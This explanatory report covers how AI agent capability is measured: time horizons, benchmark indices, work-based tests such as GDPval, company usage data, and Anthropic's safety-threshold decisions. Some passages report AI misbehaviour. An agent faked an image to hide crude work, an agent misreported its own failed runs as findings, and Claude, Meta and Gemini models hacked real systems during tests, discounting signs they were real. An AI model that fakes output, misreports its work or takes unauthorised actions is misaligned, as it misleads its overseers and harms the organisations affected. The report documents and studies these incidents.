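The results on designing new evaluations are harder to interpret. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports both the finding and the ratings but doesn't explain what the bar was. These are consistent if the bar was a competent attempt rather than an evaluation METR would run. In that case, models improved noticeably within a year without producing a design METR found useful.

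Ratings like these don't fit easily on a scale of hours. A day's work might produce either a good evaluation or a poor one, so the time taken is a poor guide to quality. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The time horizon can therefore be extended for work that a program can check, but judgment needs a separate measure, which has a much shorter history.

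### Measuring in dollars

METR has also tried a scale based on cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

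METR interviewed two of the contest's most active participants and had a model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then started from a version that people had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

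This kind of measure has no pass mark for agents to outgrow, and it includes the cost of experiments, which the time horizon ignores. But it relies on a single contest and a very uncertain figure for human labour. If people spend $5,000 on each 1%, the agents look considerably better. This measure's horizon would also change if a company cut its prices without changing the model.

### Linking tests through the models they share

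Epoch AI avoids timing people altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The statistics resemble those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability $C$, and each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(C - D)}}$$

This is nearly METR's curve. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on human working time, whereas an index of this kind estimates it from how well models do.

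Old and new tests share one scale because some models have scores on both. Suppose model A has a score only on an old test, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. For simplicity, let both tests' slopes be 1 and the old test's difficulty be zero.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

B scored 88% on the old test, which puts its capability two units above that test's difficulty, at 2. B scored 27% on the new test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. C scored 73% on the new test, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. This places C four units above A, although A and C never attempted the same task.

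The result depends on the slopes. If the new test's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put its difficulty at 4 and C's capability at 6. B's scores alone can't determine which slope is right, but a second shared model's scores could help. If that model scored 73% on the old test, it should score about 12% on the new one with a slope of 1 and about 18% with a slope of 0.5. With 100 tasks, chance alone could hide that difference, so linking the tests reliably requires many shared models.

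They also need scores well away from 0% and 100%. At a slope of 1, a score of 98% puts a model 3.9 units above a test's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. A couple of lucky or faulty tasks can account for most of that 3-unit difference. o3 alone would be a poor link between the two ARC tests, because its 3% on the second could be noise.

The calculation also assumes that B is the same system on both tests. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on CORE-Bench in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. At a slope of 1, that gap is almost three units, more than the distance between A and B. Contamination causes a similar problem. If B had memorised answers to the old test, its estimated capability would be too high. The new test would then look harder than it is, which would inflate C's estimate even if C had never seen a leaked answer.

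The largest assumption is that one number can describe a model. This works reasonably well while models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything else, but badly if developers improve some abilities much faster than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures but noted that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where training can use automatic checks, and that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to verify. An index built mostly from programming and mathematics tests would rise quickly whether or not models were improving at anything else.

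Neither scale has units of a known size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts them with degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 5-minute to 10-minute tasks may not be as big a step as going from 8 hours to 16, and five points on an index may not mean the same at the top as at the bottom. A straight line on either chart therefore doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily. Hours, unlike index points, do mean something to a person who has never heard of the measure.

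Forecasters have begun to use the Epoch index to estimate time horizons too long for METR's tasks to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives the rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam objects that in companies' records of real work, agents succeed reliably only on far shorter tasks. Even as a prediction of METR's own measure, the estimate is weakly supported, because it lies well above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its readings and the rule behind it comes from models with shorter horizons. Checking it would require many week-long tasks that people had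 completed while being timed.

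## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

Naam's doubts about 30-hour time horizons come from companies' records of how their own staff use agents. These records closely reflect real use, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or rerun them. Tests that take their tasks from paid work let outsiders do both to some extent.

### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to cover a wide range of office jobs. The company picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets World Health Organization standards. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a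 tie.

Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance when the benchmark launched, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The best result by February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 jobs that freelancers had already done on the website Upwork. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each job, and clients paid about $600. One job is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate five of their features. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

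The best agent did this on 2.5% of the jobs when the test came out in late 2025. In mid-2026, a Scale AI researcher said in HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that scores were still below 5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* soon reported higher scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

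Better models aren't the only reason for the rise. The first agents had one hour per job and little of the right software. The new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per job, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is 18 jobs, more than chance would usually produce, but the larger budget may explain part of it.

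Agents' Last Exam has about 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*, each task is a project that an expert had already delivered, and a program grades the files the agent leaves behind. The best agent passed 26% of the tasks at launch. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a partial-credit version of the score.

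That comparison covered 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable because a fallback model had handled the other nine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to match Astra. The missing tasks are therefore unlikely to explain Astra's lead, though chance still could.

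| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240 completed freelance jobs | About 1,500, from completed projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, video, 3D models | Files a program can check |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | – |
| Grader | Experts compare with human work | Experts compare with human work | Program |
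| Early result | Close to human | 2.5% | 26% |
| Later result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | – |

### How 74% and 4% can both be right

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, experts compare an agent's work with a professional's, so an employer who saw only the GDPval score would think agents were far more capable than one who saw only the Remote Labor Index score.

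The kind of work explains much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index has more visual and audio work, at which models were much weaker. Results from other text tasks look more like GDPval's. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well AI did tasks from their own jobs. They found high and rising performance across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few.

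The length of the work explains less than one might expect. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on jobs that had taken people longer. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A third test, APEX-Agents, has banking, consulting and law tasks that take about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%, far below GDPval's. Its tasks come with many irrelevant files, and its makers also revised the tasks to make them hard for models.

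High scores on GDPval may also depend on its 220 public tasks. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, wrote an extension to GDPval that developers hadn't seen, and every model did worse on it:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's unseen tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
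| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower all the scores but probably wouldn't by itself move Fable 5 from last place to first. Developers may have tuned the other models more closely to the public tasks, or Fable 5 may be better at whatever Mercor's experts added. Mercor makes benchmarks, so it also has an interest in showing that the public tasks are no longer enough.

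A benchmark score also depends on who or what grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human graders on the overall success rate of four earlier agents. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In an architecture job, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and an AI judge may be no better at using 3D software than the agent it grades.

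The same judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a benchmark score can show which of two models is better even when it greatly overstates how much of their work a client would accept.

Researchers also disagree about which work should count. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields by economic output or by a standard list of occupations. Their test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and finance, where they think the best models will matter most. That choice makes sense for tracking expensive models, but the score is then a poor guide to typical office work.

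### Trials with people

In these tests agents work alone, but most people use agents at work as assistants. In early 2025 METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster on software projects they knew well, choosing at random which tasks they could use it on. They took 19% longer when they could use it, although they believed afterwards that it had sped them up.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude Sonnet models that predate most of the agents discussed here. In a February 2026 follow-up, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR thought it likely that AI now sped developers up more than it had a year before. But METR called its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because of selection effects. For example, if the programmers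 who gain most from AI won't join a trial that may forbid it, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

In a small pilot in November 2026, METR fixed a single research task in advance and compared work on it with Fable 5 and with Opus 4.6. The work went about 1.8 times faster with Fable 5. Fixing the task stops people from choosing work that suits the tool, but the pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either is than working without AI. With only one task, it's also unclear whether the gain would hold for other research.

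Even a reliable measure of speed doesn't show whether the work was worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May survey, defining value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Someone who uses an agent to produce five extra charts in an afternoon makes charts much faster, but their report may have needed only one of them.

### Tests inside organisations

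Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February, one of its researchers tried it on tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as an employee's work would be graded. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

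This doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with far too much on it.

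Newer models have also fallen short. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, and none met the standard for an employee. Employers can use the index to choose which models to try, but even a top-ranked model may not be ready to do the job alone.

Investment bankers reached a similar verdict on earlier models. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test of 100 tasks that take a junior banker five hours on average. The bankers judged none of the work ready for a client and 27% of it unusable, but 69% said they would build on what the AI had produced.

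OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents in daily use. In October 2026, its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), they did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments to train and test models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

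OpenAI's researchers still value these agents highly. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. When a separate question asked about giving up headcount instead, the median answer was 40%. These questions were hypothetical, but the median researcher also used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

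A low success rate and a high value are compatible if failures are cheap to spot. Suppose a task would take someone $h$ hours, and an agent succeeds with probability $p$. If briefing the agent takes $b$ hours and checking its work takes $c$, and the person redoes every failed task from scratch, delegating saves time on average when

$$b + c < p\,h$$

For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, the right-hand side is about 83 minutes. A researcher who needs 10 minutes to brief the agent and 20 to check the result saves almost an hour per task. One who needs 90 minutes to check it would be better off working alone. An agent with a high benchmark score could therefore slow people down on unfamiliar code, where checking takes a long time. The calculation leaves out any useful work from a failed attempt, which would increase the savings, and mistakes that the person doesn't notice, which would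 reduce them.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares such company data with METR's time horizons. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at real work, and that the gap is growing.

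The benchmark estimates work out to between six and nine hours. Those lengths come from the rule of thumb linking the Epoch index to METR's horizons, and METR didn't measure them. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure, for Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but part of the 33-fold gap comes from an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

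METR also bases its task lengths on how long people new to a project take. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster, and replies that the gaps he found are larger than that. They are, but if the full factor of ten applied here, the remaining gaps would be about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. Differences in the tasks and in what counts as success could explain much of what remains.

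The tasks differ because METR needs ones that a program can score, while OpenAI's staff delegate whatever they think an agent might manage. Success rates will look too high if staff keep the hardest work for themselves, and progress will look too slow if they delegate harder work of the same length each month. Both companies' records also come from AI research, so they can't show how well agents do other work, such as accounting.

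Success also means something different in each case. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, whereas the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours counts only unaided work. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), using OpenAI's September data, reports that over half of the successes on tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided work therefore leaves out many of the long tasks that agents helped to finish.

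Other usage data is even harder to compare with a time horizon. Ftrain quotes Anthropic's explanation that 99.9% of turns in Claude Code last less than about 42 minutes, although METR had given a Claude model a horizon of nearly five hours. The 42 minutes is how long the model runs, which a horizon doesn't measure.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate matters most. OpenAI gives success rates for both March and October, and METR's curve can convert each month's pair of rates into a rough time horizon. The figures below assume typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

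| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than the recent trend on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. The exact minutes are not very reliable, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. But the pattern follows from the success rates. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, and success now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. With such a flat curve, a model reaches 80% success only on very short tasks.

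Naam is therefore right that people shouldn't read a benchmark's time horizon as the length of job they can delegate without checking the results. His 80% standard is also the sensible one for someone who can't check them. His claim that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest has weaker support, because it depends on the success rate he chose and on a mix of tasks that may have become harder.

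### Why work is harder than a test

A benchmark usually gives an agent all the information it needs. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the instructions and attached files contain everything relevant that the agent can't look up online. In an office, the same information may be spread across old emails, unrecorded meetings and colleagues' memories.

AA-Briefcase, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, recreates some of this with projects that would take a person weeks and include thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, the best model, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed important files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that emerge only from combining several sources.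 Those mistakes are harder for a manager to catch because the work looks finished.

Goals are also less clear at work than in benchmarks. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the agent one fixed request and grade one set of results, whereas a freelancer would normally ask questions and show the client a draft. Lee adds that a goal can change during the work, and that people may disagree at the end about whether the job was done well. Test designers have to settle such disagreements before they can score an agent's work.

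Feedback is often slow as well. A programmer's tests can find a mistake in seconds, but GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment gave no sign that the limit was too low, and a person had to notice. The critic in the Remote Labor Index partly fills this gap by reviewing drafts before a client would see them. The Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results, which suggests that some failures came from agents accepting their own work too readily. But the critic is also a model, and it can miss problems that a client would notice.

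Employers also need an agent to succeed reliably, and they need to know when it won't. On the investment bankers' test, GPT-5.4's work passed 16% of the time. It passed on all three runs for 13% of the tasks, and on at least one run for only 23%. So, like GPT-5.5 on Sierra's banking test, it did some tasks quite dependably and failed most of the others repeatedly.

A serious mistake can make otherwise good work worthless. IBTimes UK describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, whose main measure gives no credit to work that invents a citation or gets an important fact wrong. One such error among many correct points would barely lower an average across criteria, which is why work can meet 65% of Epoch's criteria even when none of it is acceptable.

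### From failures back to tests

People who use agents daily find faults that benchmark designers didn't think of, and some turn them into tests. Every, a company that publishes an AI newsletter, recommends that users build a personal benchmark from the corrections they already make. For example, a manager who keeps telling an agent to give the source of each figure can save the original request and files, run the next model on them, and check whether it gives the sources without a reminder.

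One task in Epoch's test was to make a basic chart. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated that step in its daily work. This is the clearest case here of a test result directly changing how people work, and it depended on a pass meaning that the chart was good enough to use.

A test that drops each task once a model masters it could stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of the staff's work. Tests made from corrections have a similar bias, since they include what the current model gets wrong and leave out what it already does well. Both kinds of test are useful for finding the next thing to fix, but their average scores are a poor measure of how much work agents can do.

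Companies with many users can do this on a much larger scale. OpenAI has already replaced GDPval internally with GDPval v2, which tests longer projects in consulting, finance and design. But turning a failure at work into a fair test takes skill, because someone has to supply the missing context, decide what counts as a good result and write a grader that accepts more than one answer. Agents probably can't do much of this work yet, judging by OpenAI's 29% success rate at building training and test environments.

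## What are the risks when measurement lags behind capability?

Buyers use test scores to choose between agents, and developers use them to decide how carefully to guard a model. Anthropic's safety policy names several capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. The system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 describes one threshold as the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Above that threshold, the company must protect the model well against theft and explain how it has dealt with the risk that the model pursues harmful goals of its own.

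### What a failed test can prove

Nobody can test a model on a researcher's whole job in a few days, so Anthropic used smaller tasks that a competent researcher should manage. If a model fails them, it probably can't do the job, and the company can rule out that it has reached the threshold. If it passes, it may be able to do the job or may only be good at small tasks.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time. What they learn depends on how often models without the ability pass too:

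| Models without the ability pass | Result | Chance that this model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | Fail | 1% |
| 10% of the time | Pass | 70% |
| 90% of the time | Fail | 11% |
| 90% of the time | Pass | 21% |

The last row describes a saturated test. The pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%, so it is hardly evidence that the model is dangerous, but the testers can also no longer show that it is safe.

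The first row depends on good elicitation. If a poor scaffold made capable models fail 40% of the time instead of 5%, a failed test would lower the chance that the model is capable only to 10%. Opus 4.6 made one program 190 times faster in Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup, which the model exceeded only in the experimental scaffold.

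### The decision on Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 reached Anthropic's mark on five of these seven tests of AI research:

| Task | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 100 times | 427 times |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Build a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 |
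| Complete small research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% | 66% on the complex tests |

One failed test can show that a model is below a capability threshold only if everyone with that capability would pass the test. Many entry-level researchers probably couldn't write that compiler in a week, so a model could fail the task and still be able to do their job. Anthropic decided that its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably discontinue them.

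Opus 4.6 also narrowly missed the mark for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.2 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it needed 22.5. OpenAI found many faulty tasks in that benchmark the same month, which may explain some of the shortfall. Judged by this score alone, the model would have been placed a whole level lower than the other results suggested.

That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of work on scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. The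 system card reports that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic reasoned that the threshold concerns long, ambiguous work, where people who use the model every day can see weaknesses that short tests miss. Staff said that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. The company admitted that it was in a "gray zone". It therefore wrote the report on sabotage risk that the threshold would have required, and it already had the required security in place, so a wrong answer about the threshold would have changed little in practice.

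In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but didn't think the survey could show this. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at zero.

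The questionnaire's wording may also have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. It described the questionnaire as a main input to ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the abilities it covered as ones "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it read only summaries of the conversations. The sample was also so small that even if all 16 had immediately said no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about one in six of its researchers could have disagreed.

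METR was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use before it released the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi also thought the release was correct but wrote that the process "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to give the right answer for Opus 5. In an earlier post, thezvi judged every other company's system worse.

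### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's review also objected that a model doesn't have to replace researchers to be dangerous, a point that became more important later in the year. If people chose the direction of research and AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one.

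METR had about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR internal benchmark results, including results for unreleased models.

The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered the private evidence, and its overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as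 high as 3 times.

Unreleased models account for some of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Someone who tested only public models would have underestimated the trend.

The figure also depends on the analysis. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR says the lower result could be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. The safety researcher Buck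 Shlegeris replied that the index is only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

Outsiders can't judge that reply, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its report of about 100 pages. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the public evidence is now consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to nearly a threefold one, so anyone who settles on "about twice" is relying on METR's judgment.

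METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it today, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The acceleration began around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with that guess. Staff also described finding research directions by giving Claude many ideas at once and seeing which worked. They told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few contributions entirely by itself.

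The index may exaggerate progress in some areas and miss it in others. It covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on less clearly defined work may not have sped up as much. But Rodriguez reports METR's observation that mathematics scores haven't risen much faster, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A benchmark with an answer key can't measure the ability to prove theorems that nobody has proved.

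### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

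METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment that thezvi quotes that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

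Five days after METR's study came out, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day before the filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

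The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so no measurement of this kind could have settled the dispute. The dispute was partly about wording, since "less than 2" and "about 2" are both accurate but give readers very different impressions of how much time is left.

Whether a threshold is met also depends on how it is defined. Suppose progress is now 2.0 times as fast as it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Progress could therefore meet a threshold that counts all acceleration but miss one that counts only AI's contribution.

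A change in the rate of progress also takes time to detect, because testers need results from several new models to see that progress has sped up. Anthropic avoided waiting for that evidence by relying on what it expected from future models. This is more cautious than its approach to Opus 4.6, where it treated the threshold as uncrossed because nobody could show otherwise. But Rodriguez notes that the company hadn't said what it would do, only that it was evaluating the implications. It had also removed an earlier promise to pause if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that a new version of the policy replaced that promise in February 2026 with goals on which Anthropic grades itself.

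### Cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability, but the company tested for it. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set, and 45 of the 49 in Anthropic's own set. On CyberGym, another benchmark, it scored 66%. Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated all its cybersecurity tests, so the tests could no longer track progress.

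A Cybench score of 66% wouldn't usually count as saturated, and the model had 30 attempts at each challenge. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 30 attempts 96% of the time. Counting one success in 30 as a pass makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but scores then approach the maximum sooner and no longer show improvements in reliability. Allowing one attempt per challenge might have kept the same challenges useful for longer.

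Anthropic's staff had also seen Opus 4.6 do things in informal trials that earlier models couldn't and that they hadn't expected so soon, which gave the company another reason to distrust the tests. It therefore planned harder tests and put more effort into monitoring how people used the model. It built detectors that run alongside the model to spot misuse faster, and said it might block suspicious traffic in real time.

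Real software also became a kind of test. Rodriguez reports that Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such a search has no maximum score and no answer key to memorise. But it can't be repeated once developers have fixed the flaws, and it doesn't show which flaws the model missed.

More realistic testing has brought its own dangers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it saw no attempt by the models to hide what they did. Meta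 and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

In these cases, the models mistook real systems for part of a test and did damage they might otherwise have avoided, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. The incidents also show why weak tests and weak containment are a bad combination. Testers who don't know how capable an agent is can't tell how strong its containment has to be.

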